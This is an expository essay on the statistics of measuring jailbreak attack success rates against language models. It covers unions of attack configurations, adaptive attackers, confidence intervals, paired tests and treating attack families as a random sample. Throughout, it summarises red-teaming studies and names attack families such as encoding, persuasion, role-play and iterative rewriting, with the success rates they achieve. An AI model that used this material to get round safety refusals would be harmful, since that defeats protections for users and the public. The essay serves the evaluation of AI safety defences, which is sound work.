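An attacker can also try all five families on each request. The success rate is then the share of requests on which at least one family succeeds. This share, the union of the families' successes, depends on how much those successes overlap. A had 60 successes in total, 30 of them in one family. If the other families succeeded only on requests that this family also broke, the union is 30%. If no two families succeeded on the same request, it is 60%. For C, the possible range is 26% to 90%. A table of success rates by family doesn't show the overlap, so the tester has to publish results for each request.

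Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured such unions for different configurations of the same attack. They tested small open models with 100 requests and two kinds of attack. In the first, another language model rewrites the request over one to three rounds, using one of three templates. The second is an encoding attack with 36 configurations.

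| Attack | Model | Average configuration | Best configuration | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The union was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single configuration. Part of this gap may come from extra attempts, since a union of 36 configurations gives the attacker 36 tries at each request. A fairer comparison would repeat the best configuration 36 times. The distinction may not matter much to someone defending a model, because a real attacker can also make the extra attempts.

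As with A and C, the order of Mistral and Qwen depends on the measure. The mean of each model's two averages is 27.8% for Mistral and 29.3% for Qwen, which puts Mistral slightly ahead. The strongest configuration reached 81% against Mistral and 75% against Qwen, which puts Qwen ahead. Both gaps are small for a test with 100 requests. Qwen's low average under encoding may come partly from trouble reading encoded text.

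Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want papers to report the average, the best and the union of results across an attack's configurations. They accept that the best configuration's result is meaningful, since it represents what an attacker can do, but they say it leaves out the requests that only other configurations can break. It also doesn't distinguish an attack that works in nearly any configuration from one that needs a long search.

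The average is worth keeping, partly because it uses all 500 attempts in the invented test. Its standard error for A is about 1.5 points, compared with 4.6 for A's worst family, so two testers who use the same list should get similar averages. Replacing one of the five families also changes the average by only a fifth of the difference between the old and new rates. But the average depends on the list, and adding several weak attacks makes every model look safer. An average weighted by how often people use each attack is probably the most useful figure for someone who wants to know how many harmful responses a service will give.

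The maximum better reflects the threat from a determined attacker, but it depends on how hard the tester searched. A company that spends a month attacking its own model will probably find a stronger attack than an outsider who spends a day, so its model will look worse. Maximums are comparable only if testers searched equally hard for attacks on every model.

Even a thorough tester's maximum is likely to be too low, because an untested attack family may be stronger than any of those tested. If 20 families existed and the tester picked five at random, the five would include the strongest one against a given model only a quarter of the time. Testers usually choose attacks they expect to work, which makes them more likely to include the strongest family if it is known, but doesn't help if nobody has discovered it. Sampling error partly offsets this problem, since the highest of five measured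 rates tends to be somewhat higher than that family's true rate.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

With enough attempts, adaptive attackers, who revise their prompts after seeing the model's responses, generally find more weaknesses than testers who use a fixed list of prompts. Adaptive attackers can try everything on the list first, then refine whatever came closest to working.

In the rewriting attack studied by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, for example, the best template succeeded on 24% of requests against Mistral after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three. Three independent repeats of the first round would be expected to reach at most 1 − 0.76³, or 56%, so revising the prompt seems to have helped more than extra attempts alone would have. Against Qwen the rate rose from 35% to 75%, but repetition alone could have reached 73%, so the evidence that revising helped is much weaker.

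Models seem harder to compare fairly under adaptive attacks, because each one faces different prompts. But Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a valid comparison neither requires the same procedure nor is guaranteed by it. Their example is a test for toxic speech in Canada, which needs different material in English and French but can use one definition of toxicity for both. Similarly, a tester could compare two models by giving equally skilled attackers the same time and number of attempts against each. The prompts would differ, but the target quantity would be the same. The difficulty is making the attackers' skill and effort equal.

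They also argue that using the same procedure may not be enough, and give the example of a developer who trains a new model on a benchmark's test items. The benchmark can then no longer be used to compare the new model with the old one, even though the procedure hasn't changed. Published jailbreaks create this problem even if nobody intends to cheat, because a responsible company will try to block attacks it knows about. Suppose A's developer blocks the exact variant that succeeded 30 times. A's average falls from 12% to 6% and its lead over C doubles, but a reworded version of the same attack might still work 30% of the time.

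Companies also learn about and act on jailbreaks at different speeds. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, finds that they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't promise to act. A ranking based on published attacks may therefore partly reflect which companies had already patched them.

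Patching still helps because it stops people who copy prompts from the internet, who may far outnumber skilled attackers. Fixed lists are also easy to rerun, so they are useful for checking whether an update has made a model worse. Keeping the list private, as Gray Swan does, or rewording known attacks, as FAR.AI did, makes it harder for a narrow patch to distort the results, but neither replaces an attacker who can respond to the particular model.

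Rankings based on a fixed list of attacks are more reliable at the bottom than at the top. A model that often fails against well-known attacks is weak, because an adaptive attacker could use the same ones, but a model that resists every attack on the list may still be vulnerable to others.

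## How precisely a success rate is known

Even if everyone accepts the five attack variants in the invented test and trusts the judge, chance still affects the measured rates. The rates depend on which 100 requests the tester chose, and a model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt.

### Intervals for one rate

The usual standard error gave model A a 95% interval of 9.2 to 14.8%. This method, called a normal approximation, assumes that the results of many repeated tests would form a bell curve around the true rate, and it estimates the curve's width from the measured rate. It works badly for rates near zero. After 2 successes in 100 attempts, the interval starts at −0.7%, which is impossible. After no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the attack could never work.

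The Wilson interval avoids this by considering each possible true rate θ and using the standard error that θ itself would produce. It includes every θ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measured rate p. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For A, this gives an interval of 9.4 to 15.1%. It extends further above 12% than below because results scatter more as the true rate rises toward 50%.

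The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For A, its upper end is the true rate at which 60 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 60 or more would. These intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they tend to be wider than necessary.

| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
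|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 500 | 9.2 to 14.8% | 9.4 to 15.1% | 9.3 to 15.2% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0 to 58.0% | 42.1 to 57.9% | 41.7 to 58.3% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7 to 4.7% | 0.6 to 7.0% | 0.2 to 7.0% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% |

The example of 75 successes in 150 comes from Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), who used the Clopper-Pearson interval in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* to show how uncertain a success rate from a test of ordinary size is. Common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 requests, and some studies use only 40 or 50 of them. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be larger, because their calculation leaves out the randomness of responses and real users' requests differ from those in a benchmark. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it reviewed used statistical tests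 to examine variation in success rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the normal approximation fails in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse.

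The normal interval is less reliable for robust models than this average suggests, because their success rates are close to zero. If an attack's true success rate is 1%, a tester who makes 100 attempts will see no successes 37% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate, so it is right only about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works for tests with thousands of questions, and for A's 500 attempts the choice of method changes the ends of the interval by only a few tenths of a point. But the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate with standard software, so there is little reason not to use it.

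They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and then updates on the results. For A, it is almost identical to the Wilson interval, but it also supports direct statements of probability. If all attempts are independent, the probability that A's true rate is lower than B's is a little over 80%. This figure depends on the starting assumption, but it is more useful to someone choosing between the two than the p-value of 0.35.

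### Comparing two models on the same requests

A and C received the same 500 combinations of variant and request, so their results are not independent. The tester can compare each attempt on A with the matching attempt on C. The earlier comparison, which gave a standard error of 2.25 points and an interval of 1.6 to 10.4 points, treated the results as independent.

Pairs with the same result on both models don't help to show which is more robust. Let b be the number of pairs in which the attack succeeded only against C, and c the number in which it succeeded only against A. The difference between the rates is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of pairs, and its standard error is

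√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The totals of 60 and 90 fix b − c at 30, but b + c also depends on how many attacks succeeded against both models.

| Succeeded against both | Only A | Only C | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 2.43 points | 1.2 to 10.8 points |
| 11 | 49 | 79 | 2.25 points | 1.6 to 10.4 points |
| 40 | 20 | 50 | 1.65 points | 2.8 to 9.2 points |
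| 60 | 0 | 30 | 1.06 points | 3.9 to 8.1 points |

If the two models' results were unrelated, about 11 attempts would succeed against both, and pairing would make no difference. Pairing narrows the interval when the same attempts tend to succeed against both models. If attempts that succeed against one tend to fail against the other, the unpaired interval is too narrow, and pairing widens it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects many of the same questions to be hard even for unrelated models, and calls the gain from pairing "free". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. For A and C that would be about 1.5 to 1.7 points, as in the third row of the table. But all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers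 are correct, and models may have less in common in what they refuse.

Pairing requires the result of every attempt, which many publishers don't release. OpenAI's researchers had reported that o1 was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another older model, both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues didn't have the individual results when they checked this claim, so they estimated the counts from a published chart. On the public test of harmful requests, o1 gave the right response to 274 of 313 and Claude to 247, for a p-value of about 0.004. On the harmless requests, the counts were 232 and 222 of 250, for a p-value of about 0.12, so the public data alone did not establish that o1 was better at answering them.

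With paired data, the second result could have been statistically significant or not, depending on how many errors the two models shared. o1 mishandled 18 harmless requests and Claude mishandled 28. If they shared no errors, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.14. If all 18 of o1's errors were also among Claude's 28, it would give about 0.002. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to report records of individual attempts, which would show how many errors the models shared.

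Treating the 500 pairs as separate observations is also a problem because each request appears in five of them, and a request that a model tends to answer may succeed with several variants. For A alone, the formula for effective sample size from the Gray Swan example applies, with five attempts per request instead of many attempts per contestant. If ρ were 0.2, A's 500 attempts would be equivalent to about 278 independent ones, and its Wilson interval would widen to 8.7 to 16.3%.

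To compare A and C, the tester can subtract, for each request, the share of the five attempts that succeeded against A from the share that succeeded against C. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these 100 differences divided by √100. C is still significantly worse if the standard deviation is below about 31 percentage points. For example, a standard deviation of 25 points gives a standard error of 2.5 points, and the difference is significant. A standard deviation of 35 points gives a standard error of 3.5 points, and the interval includes zero.

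This method is a simple case of what Miller calls clustered standard errors. In three benchmarks with related questions, he found that clustered errors were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as ordinary ones. Those figures apply to single scores. The increase is often smaller for a difference between two models, because a request that is easy for both largely cancels out. The p-value of 0.008 for A and C could therefore be too high or too low, and the totals don't show which.

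### More requests or more responses

A tester who can afford more attempts can write new requests or repeat the existing ones. The better choice depends on where the variation comes from. For one variant and n requests, each sent K times, Miller splits the squared standard error into two parts:

(variance between requests + average variance within a request / K) / n

The variance between requests measures how much the true chance of success differs from one request to another. The variance within a request measures how much repeated responses to the same request differ. Repeating each request reduces only the uncertainty from variance within a request, while adding requests reduces the uncertainty from both.

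For example, attacks succeed 10% of the time on average against both X and Y, the invented models from the comparison of one attempt with many, but the chance of success varies much more from request to request for Y.

| Test | Standard error for X | Standard error for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 1 response each | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 requests, 10 responses each | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
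| 1,000 requests, 1 response each | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

The last two tests both use 1,000 attempts. For both models, adding new requests improves the test more than repeating old ones, but the difference is much larger for Y. New requests take more work to write, so repetition may still be the easier way to improve a test of a model like X.

Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the variance within questions is usually the larger part, so collecting several answers to each question makes the comparison much more precise. For a coding benchmark with 164 questions, he estimates that a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

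Refusals may be more like model Y. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks to four small open models, 20 times each, at several levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one classification (refusal, partial help or full compliance), though some of this variation came from the judge that classified the responses. The other 72 to 82% received the same classification every time, so repeating them added no information. Classifications may well vary more for requests with jailbreaks.

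Larsen concludes that one response per request is not enough, because for one model a single response matched the verdict from repeated responses only 92.5% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat a test to find out which requests a model will answer, but a weaker reason to repeat it to estimate an average rate. A single response per request overstates the chance that the model will answer some requests and understates it for others, and these errors tend to cancel in the average.

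Some researchers rerun the same list several times and use the spread of the results as their margin of error. Wang points out that this measures only the variation in responses. A model with no randomness would have a margin of zero, however short the list. This margin is right for someone who cares about those exact requests, but a jailbreak list is normally a sample of a much larger set of harmful requests.

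Removing the randomness from a model's responses doesn't solve the problem either. Miller warns that it can turn variation within requests into variation between them. In his example, questions have true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and without randomness each becomes a certain success or a certain failure. This triples the variance between questions, which repeating each question cannot reduce. The test also no longer measures the model as people use it.

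### Ties at zero

If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance of no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tries without a success, the one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.3%. The Wilson interval goes up to 0.38%, mainly because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

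Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, among 1,000 random variants. Counting each variant as one try, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for the share of variants that are universal jailbreaks against each model. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 10⁸ combinations, so 0.3% of them would still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit is much weaker for any single core strategy, because each was tested with only about 43 variants, and no successes in that many tries leaves an upper limit of 6.7%.

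The data clearly separate these two models from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI gave every model the same variants, so the models can be compared variant by variant. Eighteen variants were universal jailbreaks against Gemini but not Claude, and none were the other way round. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 18 going against Gemini would have been (1/2)^18, or about 1 in 262,000.

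Claude and GPT show no such differences, so the test provides no evidence about which is more robust. Their true rates may be far apart. If 0.02% of variants were universal jailbreaks against one model and 0.1% against the other, both would still score zero in about 30% of tests with 1,000 variants. The 500 expert variants also scored zero against both models, so they don't show which is more robust either. They make it more plausible that both are robust, because they were much stronger attacks than the random ones. But the expert chose them by hand, so a tester cannot add them to the random variants and claim a limit of 3 in 1,500.

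Breaking a tie at zero takes a much larger test. To separate true rates of 0.1% and 0.3% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a tester needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 0.002²

or 7,800 independent tries per model. Even then the tester would expect only about 8 successes against one model and 23 against the other. Pairing could at best halve the number, if every variant that worked against the stronger model also worked against the weaker one. For FAR.AI, 7,800 tries would mean nearly eight times as many random variants as it used.

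An option that takes less work is to compare the two models by the share of individual attempts that succeeded in FAR.AI's first screening stage, but a ranking based on that rate would measure something different.

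## Whether attack families are a fixed list or a sample

The 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.4 points for the gap between models A and C treats the five attack variants as fixed. It accounts for how the rates might have differed with another 100 requests, but not with other attacks. The rates by family, each from 100 attempts, show why the choice of attacks could matter.

| Attack family | Success rate against A | Success rate against C | C minus A |
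|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Translation | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Persuasion | 6% | 20% | 14 points |
| Role-play | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Automated search | 10% | 26% | 16 points |
| Average | 12% | 18% | 6 points |

Attacks from four families succeed less often against A than against C, but role-play attacks succeed more often against A. If the tester had replaced automated search with a second role-play attack that performed like the first, A's lead would have shrunk from 6 points to about 1.

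### Two claims from the same results

"A resists these five attacks better than C" is a claim about the five variants in the table. Checking it would require testing the same five with new requests. Statisticians call the attacks a fixed factor in this case. The requests are the sample, so the interval that excludes zero is the right kind.

The claim "A resists jailbreaks better than C" also covers attacks that nobody tried. Another tester could check it with five different families, and a lead for C would count as evidence against it. For this claim, the families are a sample too, which makes them a random factor. There are only five, and each contributes one number, the difference in the last column. These five numbers have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 10.3, so the standard error of the mean is 10.3/√5, or 4.6 points.

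Five values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The t distribution accounts for this by raising the usual multiplier of 1.96 to 2.78 for five values (4 degrees of freedom).

| Claim | Sample | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resists these five attacks better | 100 requests | 2.3 points | 1.6 to 10.4 points | 0.008 |
| A resists jailbreaks better | 5 families | 4.6 points | −6.8 to 18.8 points | 0.26 |

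The same 1,000 responses are therefore fairly strong evidence for the first claim and weak evidence for the second.

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni suggests choosing the analysis by considering what a repeat of the study could change. A factor is fixed if changing it would change the research question, and random if a repeat could use different examples and still address the same question. The choice depends on what the analyst means to generalise over, so the data alone can't determine it. A developer checking whether an update fixed five known weaknesses needs a claim about only those five. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public needs a claim that extends beyond the attacks tested, because the chatbot will face whatever attacks its users send.

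### Why more requests barely help

The difference between the two models' results for family k and request i has three parts:

d(k, i) = δ + g(k) + e(k, i)

Here δ is the average difference over all families, g(k) is how far the difference in family k is from that average, and e(k, i) covers everything specific to the request and the responses. The g(k) terms are the model-by-attack interaction. They would all be zero if A had the same lead over C in every family.

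The tester averages d over K families with n requests each. Averaging K independent values of g divides their variance by K, and averaging Kn independent values of e divides their variance by Kn. The variance of the mean difference is therefore

(interaction variance)/K + (request variance)/(Kn)

Only the second term contains n, so extra requests have no effect on the first.

The table gives rough values for both. A single attempt with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). If we treat A's and C's results as independent, we can add their variances in each family. The average of these sums over the five families is the request variance, about 2,415 squared percentage points. With 100 requests, that adds about 24 to the variance of each family's difference. The observed variance of the five differences is 10.3², or 106, so the interaction variance is about 106 − 24 = 82.

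The variance of the mean is then 82/5 + 2,415/500, or 16.4 + 4.8 = 21.2, which gives a standard error of 4.6. Unlimited requests with the same five families would remove the 4.8 and leave a standard error of √16.4, or about 4.0. The interval would still run from about −5 to 17 points. Spreading the original 500 attempts per model over ten families, with 50 requests each, would help more, because it would halve the first term and leave the second unchanged, lowering the standard error to about 3.6.

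This calculation treats the requests in each family as separate draws, although the tester used the same 100 requests in all five families. If A handles some requests better than C whatever the attack, the variance has a third term, which shrinks with n but not with K. The family-level interval omits this term, so it may be slightly too narrow. Unlimited requests would also remove this term, so the limit is still about 4.0.

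The formula also leaves out how strong each family is overall. Role-play succeeds 25% of the time on average against A and C, and encoding 7%, but both models faced both attacks, so this variation cancels in the difference between their success rates. If the tester had used a different five families for each model, with the same spread of success rates, the standard error would have been about 5.4 points instead of 4.6. How much the choice of families matters for real models depends on the size of the interaction between model and family.

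### Why five is so few

Attempts from one attack family form a group, so the tester could use the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends for related questions. But his examples have between 250 and 1,045 groups, and with only five, his formula gives standard errors that are too small. For A and C it gives 4.1 points, which is too low because the formula in effect divides by 5 where the usual standard deviation divides by 4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of −2.1 to 14.1 points. Intervals like this from five groups contain the true value only about 85% of the time, even if the differences follow a bell curve.

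Software can make this mistake easy to overlook. *evalci* (2026), a software library based on Miller's methods, treats an evaluation as a table of items, and its main example of a group is repeated answers to one item. A tester who grouped the jailbreak results by request would get a correct confidence interval for the five attacks but could easily mistake it for one that covers jailbreaks in general.

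The t interval corrects for the small number of families, but it assumes that their true differences follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to check that. Even if the assumption holds, the spread between families is very uncertain. Its estimated standard deviation is 10.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 30 points.

A sign test avoids the assumption by counting only which model did better in each family. If neither model had an advantage, each family would be equally likely to favour either, and all five would favour the same one with probability

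2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The smallest two-sided p-value that a sign test can produce with five families is 0.0625. Even if one model had the lower rate in all five, the result would miss the 5% level, however large the gaps and however many requests the tester used. Reaching that level takes at least six families, because six out of six gives 0.031. Model A has the lower rate in four families out of five, for a p-value of 0.375. Another test, which keeps the sizes of the differences and reverses their signs in all 32 possible ways, gives 0.31 here and has the same minimum of 0.0625.

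A one-sided test can reach a p-value of 0.031 with five families, but only if the tester predicted which model would win before seeing any results. The t interval can also exclude zero, and would run from 4.0 to 8.0 if the differences had been 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. That extra precision comes entirely from assuming the differences follow a bell curve, so a significant result from five families is only as believable as that assumption.

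### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists have debated this problem for about sixty years. A typical experiment on language might compare how people respond to 20 nouns and 20 verbs, with the aim of learning about nouns and verbs in general. But the standard analysis treated only the people as a sample. A significant result therefore meant that other people would probably respond in the same way to the same 40 words, though other words might have produced no difference.

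In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) traces the argument to a 1964 paper by the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman and credits a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark with making it influential. Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the true effect was zero. In extreme cases, tests that ignored variation either between people or between words found an effect at least ten times as often as they should have.

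Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that the same problem affects experiments that use photographs of people, rather than words, to represent social groups. Their remedy is a mixed model, which estimates separate variances for the participants and the stimuli and includes both in the uncertainty. In a jailbreak test, the requests correspond to the participants and the attacks to the stimuli.

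The correction can be large. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had viewed ten angry faces and ten fearful ones. The standard analysis found a stronger response to the angry faces in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, with an estimate 3.3 times its standard error. Treating the faces as a sample reduced that ratio to 0.7. The standard analysis found a difference between angry and fearful faces in 27 of 100 brain regions, and the corrected analysis found none.

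The effect of the correction depended on the number of stimuli. In another task from the same project, nearly everyone heard the same six stories, and the correction reduced the average ratio by 45%. For arithmetic problems, which a program chose for each person from more than 7,000, it reduced the ratio by only 4%. In simulations, the overstatement grew as the researchers added participants and shrank as they added stimuli. A jailbreak test with thousands of requests and five attacks is like a study with many participants and few stimuli, the combination that produces the worst overstatement.

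A whole literature can have the same problem if everyone reuses the same materials. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", the finding that groups take greater risks than individuals. Nearly all the evidence for it came from one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. The paper recommends repeating a study with new stimuli as well as new participants. Agreement among several jailbreak rankings may likewise be weaker confirmation than it appears, if their publishers took the attacks from the same papers and forums.

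In these experiments an angry face appears in only one of the two conditions, whereas a jailbreak test sends each attack to both models. Raaijmakers and colleagues have argued that the fallacy matters much less when researchers match their materials across conditions. Schuurman (2011) summarises them as saying that the ordinary analysis is enough if the matching is careful. Sending the same attacks to both models is about as careful as matching gets, and it removes the variation in how strong the families are, but it can't remove the interaction between model and family. Role-play would still favour C, and a different set of families might contain more attacks like it.

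### Attacks that nobody drew at random

Westfall and colleagues call stimuli "random" if other stimuli could have served the same purpose equally well, even if nobody chose them haphazardly. By that definition attack families are usually a random sample, even though testers choose them because they are well known, easy to run or likely to work. A tester who wants to know about jailbreaks could have used a different five.

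This answer determines which analysis fits the claim, but it doesn't make the five families representative. A 95% interval describes what would happen over many random draws, and a hand-picked list can be biased in ways that no interval measures. For example, one company may have patched more of the published attacks than another. The interval of −6.8 to 18.8 points therefore assumes that the five families are as good as a random draw. Because they aren't, the general claim is even less certain than that interval suggests, and the narrower interval still can't be used to support it because it applies only to these five families.

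Simonsohn disagrees more deeply with the sampling view. He and two colleagues argue that researchers should choose stimuli mainly to rule out other explanations for an effect. They say five to ten stimuli are often enough for this, and that how consistent the results are matters more than their average. He reanalysed a study that used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people would reveal someone's secret. The average difference was highly significant, but nearly half the pairs showed little or no effect. The pair with the largest effect involved self-harm, and he suspects that people revealed that secret to help.

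Looking at each family separately is useful in jailbreak tests too. A's developer can learn more from the 10-point role-play gap than from the 6-point average, although the gap's standard error is about 6 points, so the developer would want more attempts before relying on it. But a ranking uses the average to predict how models compare on attacks outside the test. Simonsohn's advice on the number of stimuli is for explaining an effect, so it doesn't show that five families are enough for that prediction.

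Overlap between families reduces the effective sample size further. Persuasion and role-play attacks may both work by giving the model a reason to treat a request as acceptable. If so, a model that resists one will tend to resist the other. Timm and colleagues face a similar problem in estimating the cost of finding a jailbreak. For each pair of variants, they divide the number of techniques that both use by the number that at least one uses, leaving out any technique that every variant shares. If this overlap is the same for every pair and all the variants count equally, it replaces ρ in the formula for effective sample size. Five variants with an overlap of 0.25 would count as only 2.5 distinct ones, though shared techniques imperfectly predict shared results.

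The spread of the results doesn't reveal this problem. If all five families relied on a mechanism that A happens to resist, the five differences would be close together and the interval would be misleadingly narrow. Because families can overlap, the sample size also depends partly on how the tester divides up attacks. Splitting role-play into four subfamilies raises K from 5 to 8 without adding much information. The safest choice is to count the broadest groups within which a model's weaknesses are likely to be correlated.

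The set of possible attacks also changes as people invent new ones and companies patch old ones, so a random sample from this year's attacks might not represent next year's. Statistics can't solve this, because nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet. A tester can state the date of the claim and repeat the test, and Timm and colleagues plan to revise their set of attacks periodically for this reason.

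### Making the claim fit the data

A tester with results from five families can make the smaller claim that these five variants had a lower success rate against A than against C, for requests like the ones in the test. The data support this claim, and it is sometimes useful. It has to be about variants rather than families because the tester used only one variant from each family. A's 30% could come from a weakness to role-play in general or to that particular prompt, and the tester can't tell which from a single variant.

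A more ambitious tester can define the set of attacks that the claim covers. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to write down the choices that define their target quantity, and call these choices a probabilistic threat model. The model includes a distribution for the requests but lists the attacker's methods under the attack conditions. To treat attacks as a sample, the tester must also say how likely each attack is. For example, the tester could define the set as the attacks that people posted on a named forum in the past year, weighted by how often others copied them.

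Once the tester has a definition, the choice between fixed and random becomes a matter of degree. If the threat model lists N equally weighted families and the tester picks K of them at random, the interaction term in the variance is multiplied by (1 − K/N). With 5 families out of 20, the term falls from 16.4 to 12.3, and the standard error is about 4.1 points. With all 20, the term would be zero because no family would be left out. Westfall and colleagues make the same exception for an experiment on single-digit numbers that uses every digit. A company that wants to know only about the five attacks in its own logs, and tests all five, can also treat them as fixed.

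Writing down a rule for choosing attacks helps even without a complete list. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind Simonsohn's article, describes the usual choice of stimuli in psychology as unsystematic, undocumented and impossible to reproduce. It proposes dividing the possible stimuli into groups and sampling from each by a stated procedure. Other researchers can then repeat the choice of stimuli as well as the experiment.

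FAR.AI came closest to this ideal with its 1,000 random variants. Because FAR.AI drew them at random, the intervals around its counts of universal jailbreaks have their standard statistical meaning. They support the claim that another 1,000 variants drawn the same way, with the same requests, judge and model versions, would very probably produce more universal jailbreaks against Grok than against Gemini. This claim covers all the variants the procedure could produce, most of which nobody has tried.

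The claim depends on how the procedure weights its draws. FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over the core strategies, so its results are shares of draws. They would equal shares of all possible combinations only if every core strategy allowed the same number of combinations. They also are not the rates that skilled attackers would achieve, since the expert's counts were much higher.

Random drawing also lets researchers estimate what each technique contributes. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random variants with and without a given technique. Since the draw decided which variants included it, the other techniques should be balanced between the two groups on average. The same comparison is less reliable for the expert's variants, because the expert tended to combine effective techniques.

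FAR.AI used all 23 core strategies on its list, so for claims about that list, the strategies are fixed and add no sampling error. Those claims don't extend to a 24th strategy. For claims about jailbreaks in general, the 23 strategies are a sample, and the roughly 43 variants of each are repeated observations within a group. The sample size is then closer to 23 than to 1,000, and nobody drew the 23 at random. Drawing more variants would not extend the results to adaptive attacks, because FAR.AI's procedure cannot produce them.

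## Whether models' weaknesses agree across attack families

A tester can rank models with only a few attack families if the model that best resists one family also best resists the others. But if each model has its own weak spots, the ranking depends partly on which families the tester chooses. The larger the model-by-attack interaction, the closer models are to the second case. The interaction was large for A and C in the invented test, but for real models it has to be measured, and one common way of measuring it is misleading.

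### Separating interaction from noise

Model-by-attack interaction is what remains of a model's result for one family after allowing for how robust the model is overall and how strong the family is overall. To estimate it, the tester first works out what the result would be without any interaction:

model's average + family's average − overall average

The overall average success rate against A and C is 15%. Role-play averages 25% against the two models, and A's average across attacks is 12%. Without interaction, role-play would therefore succeed against A 12 + 25 − 15 = 22% of the time. The actual rate is 30%, so the interaction is 8 points. For C, the predicted rate is 28% and the actual rate is 20%, so the interaction is −8 points. Encoding shows no interaction, since the predicted and actual rates for A are both 4%.

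These remainders also contain sampling noise. But if A's true lead over C were the same in every family, noise alone would spread the five differences this widely in fewer than 2 of 1,000 tests. So A's lead over C probably does vary by family. The variance of this interaction, estimated earlier at 82 squared points for the difference between the two models, is 41 for each model.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a weak attack succeeds against one model 2% of the time and against another 11% of the time, while a strong attack succeeds 20% and 60% of the time. The gap grows from 9 points to 40, which is a large interaction in percentage points. On a log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for success rates, there is almost no interaction, because the odds of success are about six times as high against the second model with both attacks.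 An interaction like this one changes the gap between two models but not their order.

### Why counting reversals proves little

A reversal happens when the model that does better on most attacks does worse on one of them. Researchers often count reversals to show that different models have different weaknesses. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied software that sends each request to whichever of several models seems safest for it. Such software is useful only if the models' weaknesses differ. In results from HarmBench, a 2024 jailbreak benchmark, they found that 43.8% of model pairs reversed on at least one of 16 attacks.

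They then simulated how many reversals would occur if no model were more robust than any other:

1. Give every model the same true success rate for a given attack.
2. For each model and attack, draw a random number of successes in 139 attempts at that rate.
3. Count the pairs of models that reverse on at least one attack, and repeat the whole process many times.

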